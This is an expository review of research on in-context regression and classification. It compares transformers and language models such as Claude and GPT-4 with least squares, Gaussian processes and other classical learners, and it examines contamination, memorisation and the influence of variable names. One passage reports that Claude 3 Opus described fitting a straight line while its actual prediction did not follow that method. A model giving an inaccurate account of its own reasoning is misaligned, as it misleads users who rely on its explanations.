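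In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how broad the training tasks must be. They drew 10-dimensional weight vectors of length 1 from a *spherical cap*, which contains every such vector within a certain angle of a fixed direction. They trained transformers on caps with angles from 15° to 180° and tested them on narrow bands all over the sphere.

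Transformers trained on weight vectors from a cap narrower than about 120° did well on new vectors inside the cap and worse on those outside it. When the cap was wider, they did about equally well everywhere, including on vectors pointing almost directly away from its centre. The threshold was the same in networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers. With output noise of variance 0.25, it was about 135°.

A 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere in 10 dimensions, so training on one excludes little of the sphere. In three dimensions it covers only 75%, but the threshold was still close to 120°. Transformers trained well below the threshold, on a 45° cap that covers less than 1% of the sphere in 10 dimensions, also had some success outside that cap.

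Transformers trained on 90° caps also lack a symmetry that least squares has. Reversing the signs of all outputs turns a task with weights $w$ into one with weights $-w$, and least squares reverses its prediction. A 90° cap covers half the sphere and contains one vector from every opposite pair. A transformer with this symmetry would need training on only that half, but these transformers did worse on the other half.

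Narrow training also helped on short prompts from inside the cap, where the specialised transformers had lower errors than least squares because they had learned which weight vectors were likely. Above the threshold, the transformers performed much like least squares, though their error did not reach zero after 10 noiseless examples.

The number of training tasks mattered, as Raventós and colleagues also found. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks, varying the number of tasks from 4 to 2,048 along with the width of the cap. Some networks handled only the tasks they had trained on, others handled new tasks inside the cap, and those trained on enough tasks from a wide enough cap handled tasks from anywhere on the sphere.

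Goddard and colleagues attribute the failure that Hill and colleagues found to orthogonal weight vectors having an inner product of zero, which they regard as no similarity. The experiments also differ because even a narrow cap contains weight vectors with components in every direction, whereas a 10-dimensional subspace leaves out 10 directions completely. The cap results therefore show that transformers can generalise to new combinations of familiar directions, but not that they can handle entirely new directions. When Goddard and colleagues restricted the inputs, rather than the weight vectors, to a cap, they again found a threshold, at about 105°, but the results were noisier.

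The transformer also benefits from training on inputs at several scales, which least squares doesn't need. Hill and colleagues trained a transformer on inputs at one, two and three times the usual size, and its errors on other sizes were substantially lower than those of a transformer trained at a single scale.

*Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty* (Cao, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers match or outperform classical methods on many kinds of non-Gaussian data. When the weights came from an exponential distribution, and so were always positive, the transformer beat least squares and ridge regression on prompts of up to about 30 examples. When the weights were drawn uniformly from a sphere, it performed about as well as they did. Under extremely heavy-tailed noise, the transformer kept improving with more examples, while least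 squares and ridge regression did not.

These results are less relevant to distribution shift than they seem. Cao and colleagues state that they trained and tested each model on the same distribution in the experiments with non-Gaussian inputs. If they did the same for weights and noise, the transformers could have learned in training that weights are positive or that outliers are common, which is information least squares does not use. Cao and colleagues suggest that the transformer infers such properties from the prompt, but testing this would require training one network on several distributions.

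Some of the noise comparisons also put the classical methods at a disadvantage. Bernoulli, exponential, gamma and Poisson noise all have a positive average, but the formulas for the classical methods include no intercept. A transformer could beat these methods partly by adding a constant learned in training.

### Which versions of the hypothesis survive

These transformers do not compute exact least squares. Rounding error cannot explain their limited precision on familiar prompts, and their failures on larger inputs and new directions are much too large for an exact method. Training on more varied data reduces these failures, but an exact method would not need it.

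The weaker claim that transformers trained on broad Gaussian data approximate least squares still holds, within limits. The approximation extends beyond the training distribution. Garg and colleagues' transformer handled low-dimensional inputs and queries from other orthants, and it reproduced the double descent of least squares on noisy outputs. But the approximation requires inputs that are roughly the same size as those in training and lie in directions that training covered. Hill and colleagues are right that least squares cannot explain how their transformers generalise, but their results do not refute the weaker claim.

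Transformers trained on narrower tasks, drawn from small caps, beat least squares on short prompts from their own training distribution, so they were not approximating least squares even there.

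## Language models prompted with numbers, compared with regression methods

The purpose-trained transformers described so far were trained on millions of synthetic problems. GPT-4, Claude and other language models were trained to predict text, but they can also continue a list of input-output pairs with a reasonable output. They are harder to compare with regression methods, partly because of how they handle numbers.

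A language model reads "−81.93" as a few tokens and writes its answer one token at a time. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) points out that neither these tokens nor the usual training loss directly encodes numerical distance. If the correct next digit is 9, the loss is the same whether the model puts the rest of its probability on 1 or on 8.

The squared-error argument for ridge regression therefore does not apply here. It assumes that training rewards predicting the average of the possible outputs, but researchers often set a language model to write the most probable token at each step. Suppose the examples leave three possible outputs: 2 with a probability of 40%, and 6 and 7 with 30% each. The average is 4.7, but a model with these probabilities would answer 2.

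Researchers don't know the task distribution of a language model, so they also cannot calculate the Bayes-optimal predictor for that distribution. The model may have been trained on the same data, or may use the column names to infer how the quantities are related.

### A comparison on 16 synthetic datasets

Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison in *From Words to Numbers*. Each prompt contained 50 examples, written as lines such as "Feature 0: 1.46" and "Output: 58.14", and one query whose output the model had to predict. They used 100 random prompts per dataset. They added no noise to the outputs but rounded all numbers to two decimals.

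Six datasets were linear, with up to three inputs and weights between 0 and 100. Three used the Friedman functions, standard nonlinear test formulas from 1991, and five used new formulas the researchers wrote. Of the last two, one used outputs from a random network with one hidden layer, much as Garg and colleagues had done, and the other used outputs from a random transformer block. The classical learners included linear regression, nearest neighbours, small neural networks and several methods that combine many decision trees, all with the default settings of a common software library.

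Claude 3 Opus was nearly as accurate as linear regression when only one of three inputs affected the output. Its mean absolute error was 0.14, compared with 0.12 for linear regression, 2.26 for GPT-4 and 2.58 for gradient boosting, a tree-based method. The error of linear regression comes from rounding, which shifts an input by 0.0025 on average. Multiplying that shift by the average weight of 50 gives an output error of about 0.125. Claude 3 Opus was therefore almost as accurate as the rounded data allowed.

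With errors this small, the two sets of predictions can differ by at most 0.26 on average, compared with an average output size of about 40. But as before, any accurate method would agree this closely.

Claude 3 Opus did less well when more inputs affected the output. It was among the best three methods on each dataset with one relevant input, but not on those with two or three. In another test, with three relevant inputs out of ten, it did worse than even the tree-based methods. Least squares would solve all of these problems equally well from 50 noiseless examples. When only one input is relevant, the coefficient can be found much more simply, by identifying that input and dividing an output by its value.

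### What the ranks show

Vacareanu and colleagues ranked about 50 methods by their error on each dataset, then averaged each method's ranks, so the best possible score is 1.

| Method | Linear | New formulas | Friedman | Random networks | All 16 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.67 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 17.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4 | 12.83 | 11.4 | 11.33 | 22.5 | 13.31 |
| Linear regression | 1.17 | 25.8 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 12.75 |
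| Linear regression with quadratic terms | 2.5 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Best small network on random-network data | 6.33 | 24.4 | 27.67 | 1.0 | 15.31 |
| Gradient boosting | 24.83 | 9.6 | 8.67 | 8.5 | 15.0 |
| Best nearest-neighbour version overall | 29.67 | 18.2 | 25.67 | 10.0 | 22.88 |

Claude 3 Opus's ranks do not rise and fall with those of any one of these models, as they should if it fitted that model to every prompt. Linear regression is almost unbeatable on linear data but poor on the new formulas, where Claude 3 Opus has the best average of all the methods. The small network comes first on both random-network datasets and does badly on the Friedman functions, while Claude 3 Opus does well on the Friedman functions and badly on the random networks. Linear regression with quadratic terms has a similar overall average to Claude 3 Opus, but does much better on the random networks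 and much worse on the new formulas.

This is good evidence that the model doesn't always fit one of the simple learners in the table, but weaker evidence against simple models in general. A language model could use whichever method suits the prompt, as the transformers constructed by Bai and colleagues do, or it could use a single flexible method that the comparison left out. For example, the baselines did not include Gaussian process regression, and their version of kernel ridge regression fits only straight lines by default.

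The averages also combine very different results. On the five new formulas, Claude 3 Opus had a mean rank of 7.2 with a standard deviation of 12.76, which is possible only if it ranked first or second on four of them and 30th on the other.

Ranks are a poor measure of similarity because they ignore the size of the differences and depend on which other methods are included. The comparison on the linear data included six small networks and several versions of linear regression, so a tiny increase in error could lower a method's rank by several places. Default settings also affect ranks. Ridge regression with the default penalty of 1 makes the weights about 2% too small on 50 examples, which is enough to put it in 15th place on the linear data. With a smaller penalty, it would have nearly equalled linear regression.

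Comparing the errors of two methods can show that their predictions differ, but not that they agree. Vacareanu and colleagues compared Claude 3 Opus with 70 versions of nearest neighbours, varying the number of neighbours, the distance measure and the weight given to closer examples. Claude 3 Opus had a lower error than all 70 on every dataset in that test, so it was not just using one of them. In the main ranking, however, nearest neighbours did better than Claude 3 Opus on the random-network data.

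### Learning from longer prompts

Vacareanu and colleagues also added up the prediction errors as the number of examples grew and checked whether a straight line, a square root or a logarithm best fitted the total. If the total follows a straight line, additional examples don't help. If it follows a square root, the error of each new prediction falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ examples, and if it follows a logarithm, the error falls roughly as $1/n$.

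For linear regression, a logarithm fitted best on the two linear datasets and a straight line on the five nonlinear ones, because a linear model cannot fit a nonlinear function however much data it gets. For Claude 3 Opus, a logarithm fitted best on three datasets, a square root on three, and a straight line only on the first Friedman function. It therefore kept learning on nonlinear functions where linear regression had stopped. The curves are averages of only three runs, and choosing the best of three shapes is a crude test. In a separate experiment with 20 runs per prompt length, GPT-4 kept improving up to 500 examples.

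The model's explanations of its method are unreliable. When Claude 3 Opus explained its answer for one of the new formulas, it described fitting a straight line and predicted 40.69. When told to give only a number, it predicted 30.91, close to the correct 30.86. On a Friedman function, it wrote out a linear formula that works out to 4,070.70 but gave the result as 436.60, close to the true 434.54. In both cases, it could make a good prediction without the method it described.

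### Had the models seen the data before?

Random inputs make it unlikely that a model saw the same dataset in training, but it may have seen the formula. The five new formulas were one precaution against this. Vacareanu and colleagues also tested Falcon 40B, a language model with public training data. It beat simple guesses such as the average output, but they do not report searching its training text for similar data.

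They then told three models which Friedman function had produced the data. For Claude 3 Opus, the mean error on the second function was 5.4 with the name and 6.4 without it. None of the nine differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. This suggests the name did not help the models recall anything useful. However, a model that had already recognised the formula from the numbers would not benefit from the name either.

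Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, dispute that these checks rule out contamination. They argue that familiar expressions closely approximate the new formulas, and give the example of

$$y=10x+\sin(5\pi x)+\cos(6\pi x)\approx 10x .$$

The original experiment uses this function on a scale ten times larger, with outputs from roughly 0 to 100. At that scale, the best straight line has a root-mean-square error of about 6. The example is therefore unconvincing, because linear regression would also have done well if a straight line were good enough. The broader objection is harder to dismiss, since nobody outside the companies can check which formulas or data Claude or GPT-4 was trained on.

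Nafar and colleagues also suspect contamination in their own experiments on real data. When they hid the column names, extra columns improved the language models' predictions by amounts that did not match the columns' importance. They did not see this in the dataset on Indian students' chances of admission to graduate programmes, which they thought was the least likely to be in the training text. But the three columns in that dataset are highly correlated, so extra columns give any method little new information.

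Results on real data are mixed. Claude 3 Opus ranked between 4th and 24th on five datasets, and once did worse than always predicting the average. It ranked 4th on Servo, a small dataset about a mechanical control system. But *Large Language Models as Universal Predictors* (2025) reports that most of the language models it tested on Servo did worse than linear regression. It attributes such failures to the difficulty of writing precise numbers one token at a time.

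### Separating recall from learning

Nafar and colleagues tried to measure how much a model learns from the prompt and how much it recalls. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to predict admission chances, insurance costs and used-car prices from one to three inputs. Some prompts used the real column names, some used labels such as "Feature 1" and "Output", and some kept the real names but replaced the example outputs with random numbers. They gave the models 10 to 100 examples, and also asked for predictions with none.

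Random outputs made the predictions worse, and more so as the number of examples grew, so the models were using the outputs in the prompt, not just the names. The names helped most with 10 examples, where models that had them generally beat ridge regression and random forests. With 100 examples, the language models performed about the same with and without names, and about as well as the two classical methods. Replacing the real names with unrelated ones, such as "Married" for smoking status, gave the same results as using no names.

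Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, ran a much larger study, with five language models and 20 scientific datasets in fields from structural engineering to biomedicine. Six of the datasets came out after the models' training data ended. The fitted methods included ridge regression, ordinary least squares, two tuned tree-based methods and TabPFN, a descendant of the prior-data fitted networks described earlier. The measure was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average of the test outputs, and negative for predictions worse than that average. The table gives the median $R^2$ across datasets.

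| Learner | 5 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, with names | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Language models, without names | 0.00 | about 0.82 |
| Three best fitted methods, pooled | −0.08 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian process regression | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Ridge regression | −0.11 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary least squares | −2.64 | 0.54 |

With 5 examples and the real column names, the language models did better than the three best fitted methods on 19 of the 20 datasets, including all six recent ones. With 100 examples, they led on 10 of the 20. The lead with 5 examples came almost entirely from the names, because without them the language models did no better than TabPFN. Correct names raised $R^2$ by 0.34, but when Ma and colleagues shuffled the names among the columns, they raised it by only 0.05.

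With 100 examples, the language models performed like flexible methods rather than linear regression. Even without names, their median $R^2$ was far above that of either linear method, so their predictions must have differed substantially. Part of this gap may have arisen because the study converted text categories into arbitrary numbers for the fitted methods, and linear models handle such codes badly.

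### Prior knowledge as a confound

A classical learner fitted to the prompt has none of this knowledge, so a difference between its predictions and a language model's can have two causes. The language model may process the examples differently, or it may process them in the same way but start from different expectations. Ridge regression pulls the weights towards zero. A learner that already expects the weights to be $w_0$ could instead minimise

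$$\sum_i (y_i-w^\top x_i)^2+\lambda\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2 .$$

On the small prompt used earlier, with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) and outputs 2 and 1, ordinary ridge regression with a penalty of 1 predicts 0 at the query (0, 1). If the same method shrinks the weights toward $w_0=(0,2)$ instead of zero, it predicts 1.2. A researcher who compared only the predictions would wrongly conclude that the two learners use different methods.

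Ma and colleagues isolated the effect of expectations with 25 textbook formulas. One gives the deflection of a beam, which depends much more strongly on the beam's depth than on its width. Depth and width were equal in every example but unequal in the queries, so the models could not learn from the examples which input mattered more. With neutral labels, the models showed no overall preference, as expected of any classical learner that treats identical columns alike. With the real names, they usually followed the correct formula, and when the researchers swapped the two names, the predicted relation reversed in 69% of cases.

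They then replaced some of the examples with ones that contradicted the names. The more contradicting examples there were, the further the predictions moved towards the examples. A simple Bayesian model described this shift. It gives the relation implied by the names, after $k$ contradicting examples, a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-kb)}},$$

where $a$ is the strength of the prior belief and $b$ is the evidence from each example. With neutral labels, $a$ is zero. Ma and colleagues fitted this model to prompts of 20 examples, up to 5 of them contradicting. For four of the five language models, it then predicted the influence of the names well with 8 to 20 contradicting examples. This is good evidence that the language models weigh prior knowledge against the examples roughly as Bayes' rule requires. It does not show that they calculate these probabilities internally, as the researchers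 acknowledge.

Choosing a prompt length is difficult because the short prompts that best distinguish the classical learners from one another also let the language model's prior knowledge affect its predictions most.

A simpler test is to rename the columns or reorder the examples, neither of which changes a least squares prediction. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, found that changing only the variable names could change a language model's error by as much as 82%. Nafar and colleagues found that sorting the examples by output increased the error, and that ascending order raised the average prediction. These language models were therefore not running exact least squares on the numbers alone.

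### What anonymous synthetic data can and cannot remove

Synthetic data with neutral labels prevents a model from using names or memorised rows, but does not remove its general biases about numbers. Akata and colleagues cite earlier work which found that GPT-3 is biased towards increasing functions. In the linear datasets of Vacareanu and colleagues, all the non-zero weights were positive, so a model with this bias would have had an advantage on short prompts, though it would have mattered little with 50 noiseless examples.

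Akata and colleagues drew anonymous functions from Gaussian processes, so they knew the best possible predictor for the test data. They gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 examples with one to four inputs. The models' errors were generally close to those of Gaussian process regression and well below those of single-nearest-neighbour prediction.

The second comparison is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. As described, the function values and the noise both had a variance of 0.001. The nearest neighbour's output also contains noise, so its expected squared error is at least 0.002, the same as from always answering zero. A language model could therefore beat nearest neighbours without learning anything about the function. Knowing the function perfectly would reduce the mean absolute error by only 29% compared with always answering zero, so errors close to the optimum are also weaker evidence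 of learning than they seem.

Akata and colleagues also examined the language model's predictions, which is closer to a test of agreement. For each prompt, they calculated how probable the model's answer was under Gaussian processes with different kernels. With one input, the answers were most probable under a kernel that produces rough, jagged functions, even when the true function was smooth. But rough kernels spread their probability over a wider range of outputs, so they penalise errors less. The test favoured the rough kernel even when applied to predictions from a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel. Correcting for this effect reversed the preference for rough kernels in some cases, although the answers still fitted short length scales better than long ones.

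## Language models prompted with labelled points, compared with classical classifiers

In classification, the language model only has to pick one of a few labels, which avoids the problem of writing a precise number. When the inputs have two dimensions, researchers can also ask for a label at every point on a grid and draw the answers as a map. Comparing these maps is a more demanding test than comparing accuracy.

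### Fragmented maps from early language models

In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) tested seven models, from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Llama to GPT-4o. Each prompt listed up to 256 points as pairs of numbers, labelled "Foo" or "Bar", followed by one more point for the model to label. Mapping a model's predictions on a 50-by-50 grid therefore took 2,500 prompts. The two classes formed clusters that a straight line could separate, a circle inside a larger circle, or two interlocking half-moons.

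More examples generally made the models more accurate. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B rose much like that of a network with two hidden layers and that of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes with the widest possible margin. But the language models' maps looked very different from those of classical classifiers. Even when a straight line separated the classes and the prompt contained 128 examples, every language model produced scattered patches of one label inside the region of the other. Larger models were usually more accurate, but their maps were not clearly smoother, and GPT-4o's map was also fragmented.

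The language models could have high accuracy despite their fragmented maps because the test points came from the same clusters as the examples. The grid also covered areas with no data, where patches did not lower accuracy. Some patches probably also arose where the model gave the classes nearly equal probabilities. When Zhao and colleagues reduced the precision of Llama-2-7B's weights from 8 bits per number to 4, the labels changed mostly where the model gave each class a probability of about 50%. A tiny error can change the label there, so a map of labels can look much more erratic than the underlying probabilities. Zhao and colleagues judged smoothness by eye and did not measure how often the language models agreed with the classical classifiers.

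Two further tests are stronger evidence against a classical method because they use symmetries that most such methods have. A support vector machine's predictions do not depend on the order of the examples, and swapping the two class names swaps its predictions. Llama-3-8B produced a different map for each of five orderings of the same 32 examples. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, the map also depended on which class had which name, even with meaningless names such as "Foo" and "Bar". These models were therefore not running an exact classical classifier on the numbers alone, but they could have been running a noisy version of one.

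### Training on synthetic tasks makes the maps smoother

Zhao and colleagues also examined whether the fragments come from the transformer architecture or from training on text. They fine-tuned Llama models on 1,000 synthetic classification tasks and tested them on tasks generated with different settings. Adjusting the attention layers or the layer that turns tokens into vectors smoothed the maps, but adjusting only the final output layer did not help as much. Training on the 128 examples of a single prompt did not help. Fine-tuning only on tasks with straight boundaries also smoothed the maps for circles, half-moons and tasks with three or four classes.

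Small transformers trained from scratch, with 0.1 to 9.7 million weights, also produced smooth boundaries. A transformer can therefore learn a smooth classifier in context, so the language models' fragmented boundaries must have more to do with what they learned from text, or with reading numbers as text.

*MachineLearningLM* (2025) applies the same idea on a larger scale by continuing a language model's training on millions of synthetic tables. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, guides the early training. The model came close to a random forest's accuracy with 8 to 512 examples, and the order of the examples had little effect. Such a model is closer to a purpose-trained transformer than to an ordinary language model, so its results are weak evidence of what training on text alone produces.

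### Early tests with more than two features

Maps can show only two dimensions, but most real tables have more columns, or *features*. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested linear classification in up to 64 dimensions. Each prompt contained 32 examples, half above a threshold and half below it. In 16 dimensions, the largest version of OpenAI's Codex was right about 69% of the time, compared with at most 59% for the smaller versions. Google's PaLM models did better than guessing in up to 8 dimensions, the most that fitted in their prompts, and size made little difference. No language model beat a support vector machine with a polynomial kernel.

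These scores are modest for the task. Each figure comes from 100 queries, so its standard error is about 5 points. The procedure also seems to draw all the coefficients of the linear rule as positive integers, so a point whose coordinates have a large sum is likely to lie above the threshold. If the coefficients are spread evenly between zero and their maximum, the sum of the coordinates has a correlation of about 0.87 with the true score, and comparing that sum with the right cut-off would classify about 83% of queries correctly. Codex could therefore have reached 69% without estimating separate coefficients.

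In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) avoided this shortcut by drawing the coefficients from a normal distribution, so that about half were negative. With 20 examples in two dimensions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about as accurate as logistic regression and a one-nearest-neighbour classifier. As the number of dimensions grew, both language models lost accuracy faster than the classical methods. In 8 dimensions, more examples steadily improved GPT-4 but barely helped GPT-3.5. With 200 examples, GPT-4 roughly equalled the one-nearest-neighbour classifier but was still less accurate than logistic regression.

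Longer prompts might narrow the gap. Zhao and colleagues cite *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that language models keep improving with hundreds or thousands of examples. But Bordt and colleagues show that classical methods can use the additional examples too, so longer prompts may improve language models without closing the gap.

### Datasets the models already know

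With real tables, memorisation is again a concern. Bordt and colleagues tested for it by showing a model some consecutive rows of a data file and asking it to reproduce the next row exactly. A model can't consistently reproduce random measurements it hasn't seen. GPT-4 could generate all of Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, and Wine, a dataset of chemical analyses. For some other datasets, such as the census dataset Adult, the models had memorised only the first rows.

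Bordt and colleagues tested how much memorisation affects accuracy by presenting the same data in different forms. On the Titanic dataset, GPT-4 predicted which passengers survived with 96% accuracy from the original file. After they altered names and changed digits that hardly affect the task, its accuracy was 82%, close to logistic regression's 79%. Such changes, including new column names, lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points across the memorised datasets but had no such effect on datasets the models had not memorised. Without this check, GPT-4 would have appeared to beat logistic regression on three of five popular datasets.

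Also removing the column names and standardising the numbers lowered accuracy on nearly all datasets, including new ones. GPT-4's accuracy on a recent income dataset dropped from 77% to 57%. As in regression, much of the models' success on real tables came from information about what the columns meant.

Garnelo and Czarnecki used a different test to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised a dataset. They removed every example of one class from the prompt and asked the model to label rows of that class. A classical classifier cannot predict a label it has never seen, so it scores zero on these rows. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for Iris and a breast cancer dataset, and to a large extent for Wine and a dataset on forged banknotes. They concluded that Claude had memorised all four datasets, so they excluded them.

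This is weaker evidence of memorisation than word-for-word reproduction, because the model could have given the unlabelled rows the missing label after detecting that they differed from all the examples. The standard instructions mentioned classes 0 and 1, which made the missing label easy to guess in a two-class dataset. Memorisation remains likely for datasets as famous as Iris, but if the model sometimes succeeded by detecting unfamiliar rows, the probe removed datasets on which it showed some real ability.

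### Four explanations that did not hold up

Garnelo and Czarnecki investigated why language models do badly on tables. They used the single-message, no-tools set-up described earlier and started with 17 real datasets and 2 synthetic ones. They removed four that Claude seemed to have learned about in training and four on which no classical method beat guessing, which left 11 datasets with 4 to 60 features.

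They report a normalised score, which is 0 for always guessing the most common class and 1 for the best classical classifier on the original data. Claude averaged 0.42, with a raw accuracy of 64%. They tested four common explanations for this low score:

- **Overlapping classes.** They moved one class away from the other in five steps until the two no longer overlapped. Logistic regression improved the most and Claude the least. With the classes fully separated, Claude was still only about 40% of the way from guessing to full accuracy.
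- **The table format.** Writing a table row by row might make its columns hard to follow. They added the correct label as an extra column among as many as 60 others, for both training and test rows. Claude found the column and copied it almost perfectly.
- **Long numbers.** Rounding the features to one, four or eight decimal places made no difference.
- **Too many test rows at once.** Splitting the test rows into two or four separate prompts left the normalised score at about 0.41.

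The second test shows that Claude can read a wide table, but copying one column is much easier than combining many. The regression results are consistent with this, since Claude 3 Opus also did worse when more inputs mattered. The last test makes a large effect of batch size unlikely. However, even a quarter of the test rows usually meant ten or more queries per prompt, so the test does not show how Claude would do with one query at a time, the setup Zhao and colleagues used.

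### The number of features

The fifth explanation, the number of features, did hold up. Garnelo and Czarnecki multiplied each dataset by a random matrix to produce versions with 1, 2, 4 or more columns, up to the original number. Each new column was a random mixture of all the original ones, and versions with more columns kept more of the original information. The eight classical classifiers stayed level or improved as columns were added. Claude was the only method that got worse, losing about 0.009 of normalised score per added column. On most datasets, it did no better than guessing the most common class when there were 16 or more columns.

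Mixing the columns spreads the signal over all of them, which could put a model that looks for one informative feature at a disadvantage. Decision trees split on one column at a time, so they should have the same difficulty, but random forests and AdaBoost, which both combine decision trees, did not get worse.

In a second experiment, Garnelo and Czarnecki separated the number of columns from the difficulty of the task even more clearly. They took two-dimensional tasks and used a random matrix to write each point with 4 to 64 numbers. The points still lay on a flat plane, so the extra columns added no information or complexity. With more columns, every classical classifier's accuracy stayed level or improved, while Claude's fell rapidly.

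This resembles the symmetry tests on purpose-trained transformers. Logistic regression can represent the same boundary after such a change, and nearest neighbours still works well if the matrix roughly preserves which points are close together. Claude's failure is therefore strong evidence that it does not run a general version of either method. Adding columns also made the prompts longer, but length alone is unlikely to be the cause. Rounding made the prompts much shorter without helping, and Claude could still copy a column from a very wide table.

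### A close match in two dimensions

Claude was more successful with two features, so Garnelo and Czarnecki looked for the classical classifier it most resembled on two-feature tasks. They built 20 tasks with boundaries of many shapes, including spirals, stripes and checkerboards. For each task, Claude saw 60 labelled points and labelled the points of a 20-by-20 grid. They repeated this ten times with the grid points in different orders and took the most common label for each point. They compared these labels with those from 252 versions of standard classifiers.

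A Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 came closest, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of cells. The next four closest were also Gaussian processes, and the single nearest neighbour agreed on 91.0%. Claude and the closest Gaussian process disagreed mostly near boundaries or in areas where the examples left the answer unclear. Garnelo and Czarnecki conclude that in two dimensions Claude behaves like a local method, one that gives a point the label of the examples around it. They repeated the experiment with another language model, Qwen3-235B, and its closest matches were also distance-based methods.

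The difference between the first Gaussian process and the single nearest neighbour is only about 48 of the 8,000 cells, so the experiment doesn't show which of them Claude resembles more. It is also weak evidence about whether Claude uses something like logistic regression when a straight boundary is appropriate, because only about five of the 20 tasks have classes that straight lines can separate. On the others, any reasonably accurate model has to disagree with logistic regression, which lowers logistic regression's average agreement with Claude however well the two match on those five. Agreement on the five tasks alone would be a fairer test of whether Claude fits a linear classifier.

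As in earlier comparisons, the language model's predictions match those of the classical classifiers partly because both are accurate. The disputed cells near the boundaries are the most informative, but they are few, and the classical methods also disagree with each other there. The result is much stronger evidence that the model behaves like a broad family of methods than that it behaves like any particular one.

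### Why one study found fragments and the other did not

Garnelo and Czarnecki's maps show broad regions that a Gaussian process can largely reproduce, while those of Zhao and colleagues are full of patches. The two studies differed in nearly every part of their set-up:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Garnelo and Czarnecki |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven, up to GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6, with a check on Qwen3-235B |
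| Examples per prompt | 8 to 256 | 60 |
| Grid | 50 by 50 | 20 by 20 |
| Grid points per prompt | 1 | 100 |
| Label on the map | A single prediction | Most common of ten predictions |

Voting alone could remove many patches. Suppose a model choosing between two labels gets a random 20% of cells wrong in each run. A single map would look badly fragmented. If the errors were independent between runs, a vote over ten runs would leave only about 2% of cells wrong, counting half of the ties as errors. Voting would not remove a patch that appeared in every run. Garnelo and Czarnecki changed the order of the grid points but kept the examples fixed, so their vote did not average over the order of the examples, which mattered so much for Llama-3-8B.

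Asking for 100 labels at once may also have made the maps more regular. A language model's earlier answers stay in its context, so it can label a new point to match those for nearby points. With one grid point per prompt, each label is independent of the others. The coarser grid also hides small patches. Claude Opus 4.6 is also much newer and more capable than any model Zhao and colleagues tested.

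Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. A good first test would be to map a single run of Claude with one grid point per prompt. If the patches returned, the smooth regions would be due more to the procedure than to the model. The two studies are compatible so far, because a noisy local classifier could produce both patchy and smooth maps.

### Low agreement on wider tables

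On the main benchmark, with 4 to 60 features, no classical classifier closely matched Claude's predictions. The best of the 252 agreed with Claude on 64.8% of test rows, and the top 30 all fell between 64.0% and 64.8%. These 30 included methods as different as shallow random forests and Gaussian processes with long length scales.

Some of this disagreement follows directly from Claude's accuracy of only 64%, because of the upper limit on agreement described earlier. Always guessing the most common class would be right on about half of the rows in these datasets, so Claude's normalised score of 0.42 implies that the best classical classifiers averaged roughly 83%. Such a classifier could agree with Claude on at most

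$$1-(0.83-0.64)=81\%$$

of rows. If the two made independent errors on two-class tasks, they would agree on about 59%. The observed 64.8% is closer to the figure for independent errors than to the maximum. Of the 35 points of disagreement, the difference in accuracy forces about 19, and the other 16 must come from the two methods failing on different rows.

This argument applies only to good classifiers, and the 252 also included weak ones, such as trees with a single split. A classifier with 64% accuracy could agree with Claude on every row if it made the same mistakes, but none of the 252 came near that. Claude's low accuracy therefore explains why it disagrees with the best classifiers, but not why it disagrees with all of them.

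Randomness could explain the rest. Garnelo and Czarnecki used the default sampling settings, under which a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If Claude's answers on wide tables are partly random, no fixed classifier can predict the random part. To measure this, one could run every prompt twice and count how often Claude gives the same answer. If the answers matched only about 65% of the time, a classical classifier could hardly be expected to agree with Claude more often than that. A 95% match would mean that Claude follows a consistent rule that is missing from the library.

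### What the noise test can show

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested a version of the guessing explanation by randomly replacing some of each classical classifier's predictions with the most common class in the training data. The probability of replacement, $z$, depended on the number of features, and they tuned this dependence separately for each classifier to maximize agreement with Claude. This raised agreement by at most 0.64 points, and they conclude that Claude does not behave like a standard classifier that increasingly falls back on the most common class.

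The test cannot support that conclusion, because adding noise to a classifier usually lowers its agreement with another noisy one. Let $A_f$ be the original classifier's agreement with Claude on some dataset, and $A_{\text{maj}}$ the agreement from always predicting the most common class. The expected agreement of the noisy classifier is

$$(1-z)A_f+zA_{\text{maj}}.$$

This is linear in $z$, so its maximum is always at $z=0$ or $z=1$. Tuning for agreement therefore leads to either no noise or pure noise, regardless of what Claude is actually doing.

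For example, suppose that Claude copied a classifier on 60% of rows and gave the most common class on the other 40%, and that the classifier predicts that class half the time. The classifier would agree with Claude on $0.6+0.4\times0.5=80\%$ of rows, and always predicting the most common class would agree on 70%. Adding the correct amount of noise, by replacing a random 40% of the classifier's predictions with the most common class, would lower its agreement to $0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.7=76\%$. Tuning the noise to maximise agreement would therefore choose none and show no gain, even though the explanation was true.

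A better test would use only the rows where Claude and the classifier differ. If Claude falls back on the most common class, it should give that label to nearly all of them. Until someone tries this, a classical method combined with guessing could still explain Claude's behaviour on wide tables.

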